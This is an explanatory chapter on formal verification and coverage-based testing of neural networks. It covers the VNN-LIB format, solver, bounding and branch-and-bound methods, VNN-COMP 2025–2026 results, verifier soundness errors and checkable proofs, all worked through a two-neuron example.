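Researchers have made more progress on the language than on the content. Most verifiers now accept properties written in VNN-LIB, a shared format that the field also uses for its annual competition. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out a new version with a precise grammar and meaning. The user declares a network's inputs and outputs, then lists conditions on them. These conditions cannot contain "for every" or "there is", so the user describes a violation and the verifier looks for an input that fits the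 description. After a line that gives the version, the radius-0.1 property of the two-neuron example looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [2]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.5) (<= X[0] 0.7)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.25) (<= X[1] 0.45)))
(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

Indices start at zero, so X[0] is x1 and Y[1] is score B. The last line describes the failure, in which B scores at least as high as A. No input meets all the conditions, so the property holds. Widening the bounds to radius 0.2 lets the input (0.4, 0.55) meet them all, so the property fails. This style also prevents the quantifier slip, because the user has to name label A before the search begins.

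Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so different tools came to accept incompatible variants. A file could describe only one network with one input and one output, so it could not directly state a property of two copies of a network. Katz and colleagues had needed two copies to express global robustness, which requires any two nearby inputs, anywhere in the input space, to give similar scores. Users worked around the limit by merging networks into one file before verification, so the file they verified was not the file they deployed. Version 2.0 allows several networks and several uses of the same one. It also makes the user declare the type of number, such as 32-bit floating point, which version 1.0 gave no way to do. The type matters because verifiers often treat the numbers as exact while the deployed network rounds them.

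An important part of a property's meaning still lies outside the VNN-LIB standard, because VNN-LIB files refer to networks stored in ONNX, a format with no formal definition of what its operations compute. A working group formed in 2024 to write a definition for a safety-related subset of ONNX, but had announced no release date by 2026. Roy and colleagues list what any network format must define before a property of its networks has an exact meaning, and leave ONNX to supply those definitions. They checked the consistency of their own part in Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs. Under their design, the same property file can have different meanings under different versions of ONNX. They note that people sometimes leave out the versions when they report a verification, so a certifier should ask for the VNN-LIB and ONNX version numbers along with the property.

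The language can express any statement that can be written as arithmetic comparisons between a network's inputs, outputs and hidden values, such as the ACAS Xu requirements and local robustness. It cannot express "the image contains a pedestrian" unless someone first builds another network to decide whether that is true, and that network would need a specification too.

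## Proving the property with a verifier

If a verifier finds an input that breaks the property, anyone can confirm the result by running the network on that input. Showing that no such input exists is harder. In the two-neuron example, the radius-0.1 property requires label A throughout the region around p. The example is small enough to try all four classes of method in Huang and colleagues' survey: exact answers, one-sided bounds, converging bounds and statistical estimates.

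### Exact answers

In that region z1 runs from 0.55 to 1.15, so the first neuron is always active. z2 runs from −0.4 to 0.2, so the second neuron is active for some inputs and inactive for others. A neuron like this is called undecided, and such neurons make verification hard.

Some exact methods, such as Reluplex, use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether a list of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. The verifier gives the solver the network's equations and the conditions in the property file.

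*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The verifier handles weighted sums with linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy linear equations and inequalities. ReLUs don't fit this method because the function bends at zero, so the verifier first solves the problem without them. If this easier problem has no solution, the property holds. If it has a solution that also obeys the ReLUs, that solution is a counterexample. Otherwise the verifier picks one ReLU, makes two copies of the problem (one with the neuron active, one with it inactive) and repeats the procedure on each. Reluplex delays this splitting by trying to repair one violated ReLU condition at a time.

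The other family uses mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take a ReLU with input z and output y, and suppose z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The verifier adds a switch d that must be 0 or 1, and replaces the ReLU with four linear conditions:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·d
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

When d = 0, the third condition forces y to be 0, and the second then allows only inputs where z is at most 0, which is the inactive half of the ReLU. When d = 1, the second and fourth conditions together force y to equal z, and the first allows only inputs where z is at least 0, which is the active half.

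For the second neuron of the example, l is −0.4 and u is 0.2, so the last two conditions are y ≤ 0.2·d and y ≤ z2 + 0.4·(1 − d). The solver minimises the margin, z1 − y − 0.5, and returns 0.05 at the input (0.5, 0.45), with d = 0. This minimum is positive, so the property holds.

The limits l and u must be correct, or the conditions would exclude inputs that the network can receive. They should also be tight, because solvers usually begin by letting d take any value between 0 and 1, and loose limits make that first approximation poor.

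### One-sided bounds

A one-sided method computes a number that the margin can't fall below. If the number is positive, the property holds. If it isn't, the method returns "unknown", because the true minimum may be higher.

The simplest version tracks a separate range for each neuron and takes about as much computation as running the network twice. In the example, it gives the inconclusive box from earlier, with A at least 0.55 and B at most 0.7, so the margin is at least −0.15. This method is a basic form of abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis. It replaces the set of possible values at each layer with a simpler shape that contains it. Better shapes record how the neurons vary together. A zonotope, for example, describes x1 as 0.6 + 0.1·e1 and x2 as 0.35 + 0.1·e2, where e1 and e2 lie between −1 and 1. The first neuron is then 0.85 + 0.2·e1 − 0.1·e2, and terms that share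 e1 or e2 can still cancel in later layers.

Linear relaxation, the approach of a method called CROWN, puts straight lines above and below each undecided ReLU. For the second neuron, the upper line runs from an output of 0 at z2 = −0.4 to an output of 0.2 at z2 = 0.2, so the output is at most (z2 + 0.4)/3. Working back from the scores to the inputs, the verifier replaces the ReLU with this line and gets

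margin ≥ (5·x1 − x2 − 1.9)/3.

The right-hand side is smallest at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.45, where it equals 0.05. Linear relaxation therefore proves the property in one pass. It also finds the exact minimum, because z2 is −0.4 at the worst input, and the line touches the ReLU there. Elsewhere there can be a gap between them. At z2 = 0, for example, the line allows an output as high as 0.133, although the true output is 0. In a deep network these gaps accumulate from layer to layer, and the final bound can be far too low to prove the property.

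These calculations are mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers, like those used to run the network itself, so a graphics processor can do thousands of them at once. General-purpose solvers are harder to speed up this way.

### Branch and bound

When a one-sided method answers "unknown", the verifier can divide the problem and try again. In the example, splitting on the second neuron gives two cases:

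- If it is inactive, the margin is 2·x1 − x2 − 0.5, which is at least 0.05.
- If it is active, the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.5, which is at least 0.25.

These cases cover every input in the region, so the property is proved. Part of the gain comes from using a single formula for the margin. In the active case, computing separate ranges for A and B would still give a minimum of 0.55 for A and a maximum of 0.7 for B, which would not prove that A stays larger.

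This procedure is called branch and bound, and Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) describe its general version in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. The verifier first runs a fast one-sided method on the whole problem. If that fails to prove the property, the verifier runs the network on the method's candidate counterexample. If the network breaks the property there, the search ends. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem and repeats the steps on each part. For a ReLU network this always ends, because once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a single linear formula.

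Checking every case may take far too long, because each undecided neuron can double the number of cases. In practice most branches end early, either because the bound is already good enough or because fixing one neuron also settles others.

The standard method examines cases in the order it creates them. Oliva, a tool by Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, starts with the cases that look most likely to contain a counterexample. On 690 problems, it was up to 25 times faster than earlier tools for networks that read handwritten digits, and up to 80 times faster for networks that classify small colour photographs. It helped most when a counterexample existed, because otherwise the tool has to rule out every case, whatever the order.

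A clever ordering cannot remove the worst case entirely. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that breaks a given property is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is therefore quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve a large class of other search problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof converts a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables satisfies every clause. The network has one input per variable, and it has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Huang and colleagues report that the problem is also NP-complete when measured by the number of inputs instead of neurons.

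The theorem concerns the hardest networks of each size, so it implies little about how hard any particular network is to verify. Verifying the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster, although the theorem still holds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original Reluplex runs took from seconds to days and that some never finished. The competition now checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. With a limit of 116 seconds per problem, three of the 2026 tools solved all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

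ACAS Xu networks also have only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons, for example by treating near and distant aircraft separately. That isn't practical for a photograph with thousands of pixels.

### Converging bounds and statistical estimates

Methods in the third class compute a lower limit on the margin and a margin that the network actually reaches, then refine both until they are equal. Many get the lower limit from a Lipschitz constant, which in the previous section gave 0.05 for the example. Running the network at (0.5, 0.45) gives a margin of exactly 0.05, so the two values are equal without any refinement.

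One sample usually isn't enough, so the method has to lay a grid over the region and refine it. Halving the spacing doubles the number of points along every input, which multiplies the total by 2^784 for a 784-pixel image. Huang and colleagues present these methods as the ones that can handle large networks, and they mention results on the image classifier VGG16. But they note that DeepGO, one of these methods, can vary only a limited number of input dimensions. A guarantee that covers changes to a few pixels is much weaker than one that covers changes to the whole image.

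The survey's classes have also become harder to separate. Branch and bound starts from a one-sided bound and ends with an exact answer, but if the verifier stops it early, it gives only a lower bound and the worst input found so far.

Statistical methods do not provide certainty. CLEVER, one such method in the survey, samples how steeply the network's output changes at many points and estimates the steepest slope from the distribution of the largest values. Ian Goodfellow objected that the true slope may be steeper than the estimate, which Huang and colleagues describe as a soundness problem.

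In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators set an acceptable failure probability and developers show that they meet it. They use a tool called RoMA, which changes an input at random many times and records the highest score that any wrong label receives each time. It then checks whether these scores follow a bell curve, and transforms them if they don't. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong label would cross a set threshold. RoMA needs no access to the network's weights, which is useful when a company won't share them.

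RoMA estimates how often random perturbations cause a failure, whereas a proof establishes that no failure exists. At radius 0.12 the two-neuron property is false, because inputs near the corner (0.48, 0.47) get label B. Those inputs fill only about one part in 2,300 of the square, so a thousand random samples would miss them about 65% of the time. Someone concerned with random sensor noise may accept a failure rate that low, but an attacker would target the corner. Levy and Perl accept this limit and offer their certificate for random faults only.

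On ACAS Xu networks, they report that RoMA's estimates differed from exact probabilities by less than 1%, and that RoMA took under 16 minutes whereas the exact method took hours. These results are little evidence of how accurate RoMA is for very rare failures, such as the one-in-a-billion chance per hour that aviation allows for flight control. An estimate of a probability that small depends on the far end of the fitted curve, where there may be no samples. Levy and Perl also acknowledge that the bell-curve assumption fails for some kinds of input.

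### What verifiers could handle by 2026

The VNN-COMP competition has taken place every year since 2020 and now includes the ACAS Xu problems. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for each correct answer, loses 150 for each wrong one, and gets nothing for "unknown" or for running out of time. Whoever proposes a set of problems also sets its time limits, often between 20 seconds and a few minutes per problem.

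*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with 16 regular sets of problems and nine extended ones. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third.

The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,373 problems in 24 regular sets. Alpha-beta-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 problems, or 94%. Vibecheck, a newcomer, solved 3,108, PyRAT 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637. Almost a third of the problems come from one set about a network with only 128 hidden neurons, which somewhat inflates alpha-beta-CROWN's share. Without that set, the share is 91%.

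SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how much branch and bound contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation, but never splits. It proved 544 properties, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 1,982, though SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

The table gives alpha-beta-CROWN's 2026 results on seven of the sets, from the report by Ladner and colleagues.

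| Problem set | Parameters per network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CORA (digits and small photographs) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
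| Tiny ImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Formal verification is no longer always intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties posed for VGG16, whose first layer alone has about 3.2 million neurons, and three other tools proved at least 15. Levy and Perl give the earlier limit as one of their main reasons for turning to statistics. Huang and colleagues gave the same limit for exact and one-sided methods, and it was reasonable when they wrote.

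Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. The CORA networks have 1,750 hidden neurons each, well within the supposed limit, yet no tool solved more than 152 of the 180 problems within the 30-second limit for each. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, measured several possible causes of difficulty on problems from their own collection and from older competitions. Having many undecided neurons had little effect on whether a verifier ran out of time when the margin depended on only a few inputs, but it mattered more when the margin depended on many inputs at once. Very loose bounds were another cause. In one older set, the 16 hardest problems had bounds thousands of times looser than the rest.

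There are better reasons than size to be cautious about the 94%:

- Some of the regions are tiny. In one set the properties cover a camera moving by a hundredth of a millimetre or turning by 0.00025 degrees. The winner solved 99 of these 100 problems, but a robot's camera moves much further than that.
- The teams that propose problems also select them. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the alpha-beta-CROWN team removed the images that were easy to prove. This lowers the share solved, but the networks come from training that already used CROWN bounds, which makes proofs easier.
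- Some types of network resist proof. No tool proved a single traffic-sign property. Those networks restrict most of their weights to −1 or 1 to save computing power.
- The VGG16 set has only 18 problems, and its description doesn't give the size of the pixel changes.

A less selective test comes from the background to another 2026 set. Konstantin Kaulen ran alpha-beta-CROWN on six image classifiers trained specifically to be provable, allowing up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. It settled 57,006 of the 60,000 cases, or about 95%, but left 14% undecided on the worst network.

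A verifier can settle a case by showing that the network fails. One of the six networks classified 58% of unaltered photographs correctly but was provably correct on only 35% at a radius of 8/255. The verifier ran out of time on just 1%, so better verification software would hardly change the result, because the weakness is in the network itself.

Levy and Perl's other objection to formal methods still applies. All of these verifiers need the network's weights, so an outside assessor can't use them on a product whose maker keeps the weights secret.

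### How a verifier can be wrong

An auditor can get a wrong result from a verifier whose algorithm is sound, because the program may have bugs and most verifiers use rounded arithmetic.

Rounding can matter a great deal if someone designs a network to exploit it. Consider the quantity

ReLU(x2 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000.

This quantity equals x2 in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers a computer can store near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding a number below 1 has no effect and the quantity is 0. Suppose the maker of the two-neuron network adds half of this quantity to score B. A verifier that works in 32-bit arithmetic and ignores rounding still finds a smallest margin of 0.05 and returns "holds". On a device that uses 64-bit arithmetic, the input (0.5, 0.45) gives A a score of 0.55 and B a score of 0.725, so the label is B.

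Even a complete verifier can be wrong because of rounding, since the theorem behind it assumes exact arithmetic. Researchers have built networks that exploit rounding to fool complete verifiers. Isac and colleagues cite two studies on using rounding to undermine a verifier's soundness. Some tools widen every bound to allow for rounding. PyRAT's developers claim this protection for calculations on a CPU, but not on a GPU.

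Rounding also makes it hard to judge which tool is right. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it met the conditions to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could find a counterexample to it, and both could be correct under the rules. From 2026 the input must lie exactly inside the region. A counterexample whose output misses the condition by no more than 0.0001 still earns points, but the organisers don't use it to penalise a tool that answered "holds". In the two-neuron example at radius 0.11666, label A wins everywhere, but its smallest margin is 0.00002. A tool could submit the input with that margin as a counterexample and get full points, and a tool that proved the property could get full points too.

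The more serious difficulty is that most of the problems have no known answer. If no tool finds a counterexample, the organisers accept every answer of "holds", so a false proof goes unpenalised. For example, on the vision transformer set, a tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties, while the next best, alpha-beta-CROWN, proved 123. The alpha-beta-CROWN team, which proposed the set, had already removed the images where an attack succeeded, so the set is a poor test of soundness, as noted in its description. ACT may have a better method or a bug. It gave ten incorrect answers on other sets, which is a reason not to accept its claim until someone checks it.

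Some points go to answers that are not claimed to be proofs. SobolBox samples many inputs and answers "holds" when the sampled outputs stay clear of the forbidden range. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On ACAS Xu it answered "holds" 115 times without a penalty, but on an image-generator benchmark two of its answers were wrong. The number of properties "verified" doesn't distinguish this tool from one that proves them.

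One remedy is to test the verifiers on problems whose answers are known. The competition includes two such sets:

- SAT ReLU turns 100 logic puzzles into networks. The answer to each puzzle is known in advance, and half of them have a solution.
- SoundnessBench contains networks with counterexamples planted where ordinary attacks rarely find them. A verifier that answers "holds" for one of these is certainly wrong.

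On SoundnessBench, which its own team had proposed, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 59 of 60 problems and got the other wrong, its only incorrect answer in the regular competition. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on the same set. Over all the regular sets, NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect answers, nnenum 58 and the basic SuperSimple 14, while Vibecheck, PyRAT and three others had none. Agate, a new tool, had the most, 955, which its developer blames on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The organisers also count missing and invalid counterexamples as incorrect answers, so not every incorrect answer is a false proof.

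Troxell and colleagues built a larger collection of problems with known answers. Each of their 225 problems is robust for a reason that a person can check on paper. One type starts with a layer that computes

0.6 + ReLU(0.5 − x1) + ReLU(x1 − 0.7).

For any x1 between 0.5 and 0.7, both ReLUs output zero and the result is 0.6. If the layer does this for every input, the rest of the network always receives the same numbers, so the label can't change, however large or complicated that part is. Another type uses pairs of neurons in which at least one is always active. A method that analyses each neuron separately has to allow for both being off at once, which never happens, so its bounds are too loose.

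Five leading tools each had up to 600 seconds per problem and no graphics processor. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 193 of the 225 problems, NeuralSAT 188, PyRAT 160, Marabou (a successor to Reluplex) 122 and nnenum 105. Many problems went unsolved because the tool couldn't read the network.

The tools made two kinds of error. In one, several tools wrongly reported that a network was not robust, often because of numerical tolerances. This happened, for example, when the radius was 99.9% of the largest safe radius, which Troxell and colleagues had calculated exactly with mixed-integer programming. Such an error wastes effort, but running the network on the supposed counterexample easily exposes it.

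The second kind appeared when they set the radius slightly above the largest safe value, which made the property false. One popular verifier reported that the property held, because it had a bug in how it handled failure conditions joined by "or", such as "B or C scores higher than A". Its developers have since fixed the bug. Any network with three or more labels needs a condition of this form, so the bug could have affected ordinary robustness claims, and the reliability of older results may depend on which version of the tool produced them.

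### Proofs that another program can check

An auditor doesn't need to trust a verifier that supplies evidence a simpler program can check. If the property fails, the counterexample is enough. If it holds, Isac and colleagues use a proof tree that records every split the verifier made and gives a short calculation for the case at the end of each branch.

The proof tree for the two-neuron property has one split, into an inactive case and an active case. Suppose that the property fails. In the inactive case, three statements must all be true: 0.5 − x1 ≤ 0, x2 − 0.45 ≤ 0 and 2·x1 − x2 − 0.5 ≤ 0. Adding twice the first to the other two cancels x1 and x2 and leaves 0.05 ≤ 0, which is false. In the active case, the statements are 0.5 − x1 ≤ 0, 0.25 − x2 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 − 0.5 ≤ 0, and adding them leaves 0.25 ≤ 0, which is also false.

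The proof therefore consists of the split and two lists of multipliers, (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Finding the multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only addition and multiplication, which a short program can do in exact fractions. By the Farkas lemma, a result from linear algebra, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution.

The proof for a realistic network can be very large. The tree may have an exponential number of cases, and the verifier also records many intermediate facts, called lemmas. For instance, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, then its input is at most 5. Verifiers store lemmas before it is clear which ones the proof will need, and this takes up memory and slows down the checker.

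Isac and colleagues shrink the proof by working backwards from each finished case and keeping only the lemmas it depends on. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the set of problems, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. It also added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time, on top of the overhead of recording the proof.

VNN-COMP doesn't yet require proofs, though Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal. The case for requiring them is becoming stronger as people start to write verifiers with AI tools. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and calls it "vibe-coded". Vibecheck gave no wrong answers in the regular competition, which is good evidence that it is reliable, but only on the problems posed there. A checked proof would confirm each new result individually,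 however the verifier was written.

A checked proof applies to the equations written in it, but the device that runs the network may round differently. The proof still holds on the device if the rounding error is too small to cancel the margin. In the example, the smallest margins in the two cases are 0.05 and 0.25, while 32-bit rounding in a network this small changes a score by less than a millionth. Even the margin of 0.00002 at radius 0.11666 would be large enough here, but rounding could cancel it in a network with many layers and large weights. A certifier should therefore ask for the smallest margin as well as the verifier's answer.

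## Testing with coverage measures

Engineers who test a network on a limited set of inputs need a way to judge whether those inputs are varied enough. Coverage measures help with this in ordinary software. Researchers began developing equivalents for neural networks in 2017, but most later studies have found them a poor guide to faults.

### Coverage in ordinary software

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that at least one test has run. Low coverage is a clear warning, because tests can't reveal a fault in a statement they never run. High coverage is weaker evidence that a program is correct, since a statement can work for one value and fail for another.

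The stricter rule for the most critical airborne software, that tests must show each condition changing the outcome on its own, is called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Huang and colleagues illustrate it with the decision

((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4)

and these four tests:

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
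| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Between them, tests 1 and 2 make each condition, and the decision, true once and false once. But a program missing the condition b = 0 would still give the correct outcome on both. Test 4 exposes the mistake, because the faulty program returns false instead of true. The full set, four of the eight possible combinations, satisfies MC/DC. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in a > 3, tests 3 and 4 only in b = 0, and tests 1 and 4 only in c ≠ 4, and the outcome changes within each pair.

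Applying these rules to the code that runs a neural network would achieve little. The code does the same multiplications and additions for every input, so testing one photograph can run nearly every line. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, so researchers looked for something to count inside the network.

### What the measures count

Pei and colleagues, in *DeepXplore* (2017), proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test. They treated a neuron as the counterpart of a statement in a program. On three networks that read handwritten digits, the standard set of 10,000 test images gave neuron coverage of only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%.

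The coverage figure depends heavily on the threshold. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested eight networks on unaltered images and found average coverage of 85.6% at t = 0 and 1.2% at t = 0.75. They also rescaled each layer's outputs so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1, whereas Huang and colleagues count a neuron as covered whenever it is active. In the two-neuron example, the second neuron's output never exceeds the first's, so rescaling always sets it to 0. A test that activates both neurons therefore scores 100% under Huang and colleagues' definition and 50% with rescaling. A coverage figure needs to be reported with its definition and threshold.

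DeepGauge, a set of measures that Ma and colleagues published in 2018, uses finer conditions:

- k-multisection coverage takes the range of each neuron's output on the training data, divides it into k equal sections, and counts the sections that the tests reach.
- Neuron boundary coverage counts how many neurons the tests push above that range and how many they push below it.
- Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the neurons that go above it.
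- Top-k coverage counts the neurons that have been among the k strongest in their layer.

Huang and colleagues' formula for neuron boundary coverage includes only the upper side, so it matches what others call strong neuron activation coverage. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) is a safer reference for the formulas.

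*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which shares several authors with the survey, adapts MC/DC to networks. Its sign-sign coverage looks at pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. Two tests cover a pair if the earlier neuron switches between active and inactive from one test to the other, the later neuron switches too, and every other neuron in the earlier layer keeps its state. Two neighbouring layers of 50 neurons each have 2,500 such pairs. In a variant called sign-value coverage, the later neuron only needs to change in a way the developer considers significant.

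Sign-sign coverage is stronger than neuron coverage, meaning that a test set with full sign-sign coverage also has full neuron coverage. Safety coverage is stronger still, because it requires a test for every combination of active and inactive neurons. It resembles testing every path through a program and is just as impractical for a large network.

Surprise coverage compares each test with the training data. One version records the neurons' outputs for the test and finds the nearest training input with the same label and the nearest with a different label. The surprise is the first distance divided by the second. Suppose the two-neuron example has two training inputs, p with label A and (0.3, 0.5) with label B. The input (0.5, 0.45), close to where the label changes, then has a surprise of 0.30 / 0.45, or 0.67. The tester divides the range of possible surprise values into segments and tries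 to put a test in each, from familiar inputs to strange ones.

### How tools generate the tests

DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and searches for an input on which they disagree. Starting from an input that all of them give label c, it picks one network j and one inactive neuron, and uses gradients to increase

(sum of the other networks' scores for c) − λ1·(network j's score for c) + λ2·(the neuron's output),

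where λ1 and λ2 are weights that the user chooses. The first two terms push network j away from the others, and the last raises coverage. The tool restricts the search to changes such as adjusting the brightness or adding black rectangles. If the networks end up disagreeing, at least one is wrong, and nobody has had to label the image.

Fuzzing relies more on chance. A fuzzer makes random changes to existing inputs and keeps the altered inputs that trigger new behaviour in the network. Odena and Goodfellow's *TensorFuzz* (2018) counts an input as new if the neuron outputs it produces are far from all those already recorded. It found numerical errors, and inputs on which a network disagreed with a lower-precision copy of itself. DeepHunter, another fuzzer, alters the contrast, blur and rotation of images, and discards results that differ too much from the original.

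Concolic testing combines concrete runs with symbolic calculation. DeepConcolic, a tool from the survey authors' group, runs the network on an input, picks an uncovered condition that looks easy to reach, and solves for an input that meets it. In the two-neuron example, p activates only the first neuron. Activating the second requires x1 − 2·x2 to be above zero, and at p it is −0.1. Raising x1 and lowering x2 by the same amount d adds 3d to this value, so d must exceed 0.033. Adding the input (0.64, 0.31) therefore raises coverage from 50% to 100%. According to *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), DeepConcolic could then test only feed-forward classifiers. For sign-sign coverage, the survey authors used linear programming and gradient search. DeepGauge has no input generator and uses existing adversarial attacks, which the next section explains.

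### Full coverage with the failure unseen

The two-neuron network is not robust at radius 0.2 around p, because (0.4, 0.55) gets label B. A tester who doesn't know this might begin with (0.7, 0.25). There z1 is 1.15 and z2 is 0.2, so both neurons are active and neuron coverage is 100% after one test. The label is A, as required, so the tester can stop without trying (0.4, 0.55).

Safety coverage is a stronger measure, but it can also miss a change of label. The first neuron is active throughout this region, so only two combinations of active and inactive neurons are possible. The tests p and (0.7, 0.25) cover both, which gives full safety coverage, and both get label A. But (0.4, 0.55) has the same combination as p and a different label, because the combination only determines which formula applies, and the result of the formula still depends on the input.

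Covering the second neuron was also pointless here. Without it, score B would be 0.5 everywhere, and no label in the region would change.

The MC/DC analogy fails in a similar way. Suppose the tester uses sign-value coverage and treats a change of label as the significant change. The inputs (0.7, 0.25) and (0.4, 0.55) then cover the second neuron, because it switches off, the first stays on and the label flips. This forces the tester to find the failure, but the label flipped because the first neuron's output fell from 1.15 to 0.25, not because the second neuron switched off. In the MC/DC table, the other conditions are constant because they can only be true or false, whereas a neuron can stay active while its output changes a great deal.

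Finer measures sometimes expose failures that coarser ones miss. Suppose the first neuron's output ranged from 0 to 1.5 in training, and the measure divides that range into k equal sections. With three sections, the tester needs an input whose output is below 0.5. Every such input gets label B, so the test exposes the failure if the input is within the region. With two sections, an input with output 0.6 covers the lower section but gets label A, so the failure stays hidden. The definition doesn't specify k.

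### What counts as a failed test

A tester also needs an oracle, a rule for deciding whether the network passed. Huang and colleagues define one for local robustness, under which a test passes if every input in it is within a chosen distance of some correctly labelled input. The definition doesn't include the network's answer, so with p as the labelled input and a distance of 0.2, the input (0.4, 0.55) passes although the network gets it wrong.

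As written, the rule only checks whether a test is valid, because an input close to a labelled one can take the same label. The tester still has to compare that label with the network's output. Inputs far from every labelled example have no oracle, however much coverage they add.

Some of the testing methods the survey lists don't concern local robustness, although it claims that all of them do. One is DeepRoad, the source of the earlier example of a driving network turning the wrong way in rain. It generates rainy or snowy versions of driving scenes and checks that the network's decision stays consistent. The survey's oracle doesn't work for such images, so DeepRoad uses a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should respond when the input changes in a known way. Here the rule is that rain shouldn't change the direction of travel.

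### Whether coverage predicts faults

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li and colleagues, 2019) raised an early objection to coverage measures. Fine-grained measures divide a network's behaviour into a huge number of compartments. In a preliminary exploration, Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout these compartments, while natural inputs were very sparse. A tool that fills empty compartments by altering images will therefore find failures whichever compartments it targets. They suggested that earlier successes came mostly from the search for adversarial examples rather than from coverage.

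Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising coverage finds more faults. They extended two standard attacks with a term that rewards even activity within a layer, which makes idle neurons fire. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks, two of which steer a car. They counted each successful attack as a fault. Across the eight networks, two attacks and four coverage thresholds, this gave 64 correlations between coverage and faults. Only two were strongly positive (0.7 or more), and 33 were negative. As the weight rose from 0 to 100,000, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with 44 of the 64 correlations between coverage and naturalness negative.

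These results are good evidence against using coverage as a goal when generating tests. They are weaker evidence about measuring the coverage of tests obtained in another way, because the added coverage term and the attack have to share the same small change to the image, which may explain some of the fall in success. The results also varied by network. At one threshold, under the same attack, the correlation was −0.23 for a five-layer network and 0.76 for a ten-layer network of the same type, so an auditor could not tell from these results what correlation to expect for another network.

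Yan and colleagues tested a different claim, that training on data with higher coverage makes a network more robust. They added altered images to the training data of each of eight networks in ten batches of 250, choosing those that raised coverage most, and retrained the network after each batch. Coverage rose, but robustness didn't rise steadily with it. Across 12 coverage measures and 11 measures of quality, every correlation was between −0.4 and 0.4. Networks retrained on coverage-guided images resisted similar images but not standard gradient attacks.

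Dong and colleagues had already reported a weak link between coverage and robustness in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). According to a later survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), they compared coverage with robustness estimates such as the Lipschitz constant and the CLEVER score, before and after retraining. Usman and colleagues concluded in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) that many of the measures were not sensitive to the variety of a test suite or its ability to find defects. One of Usman's co-authors, Youcheng Sun, also co-wrote Huang's survey and helped to devise sign-sign coverage.

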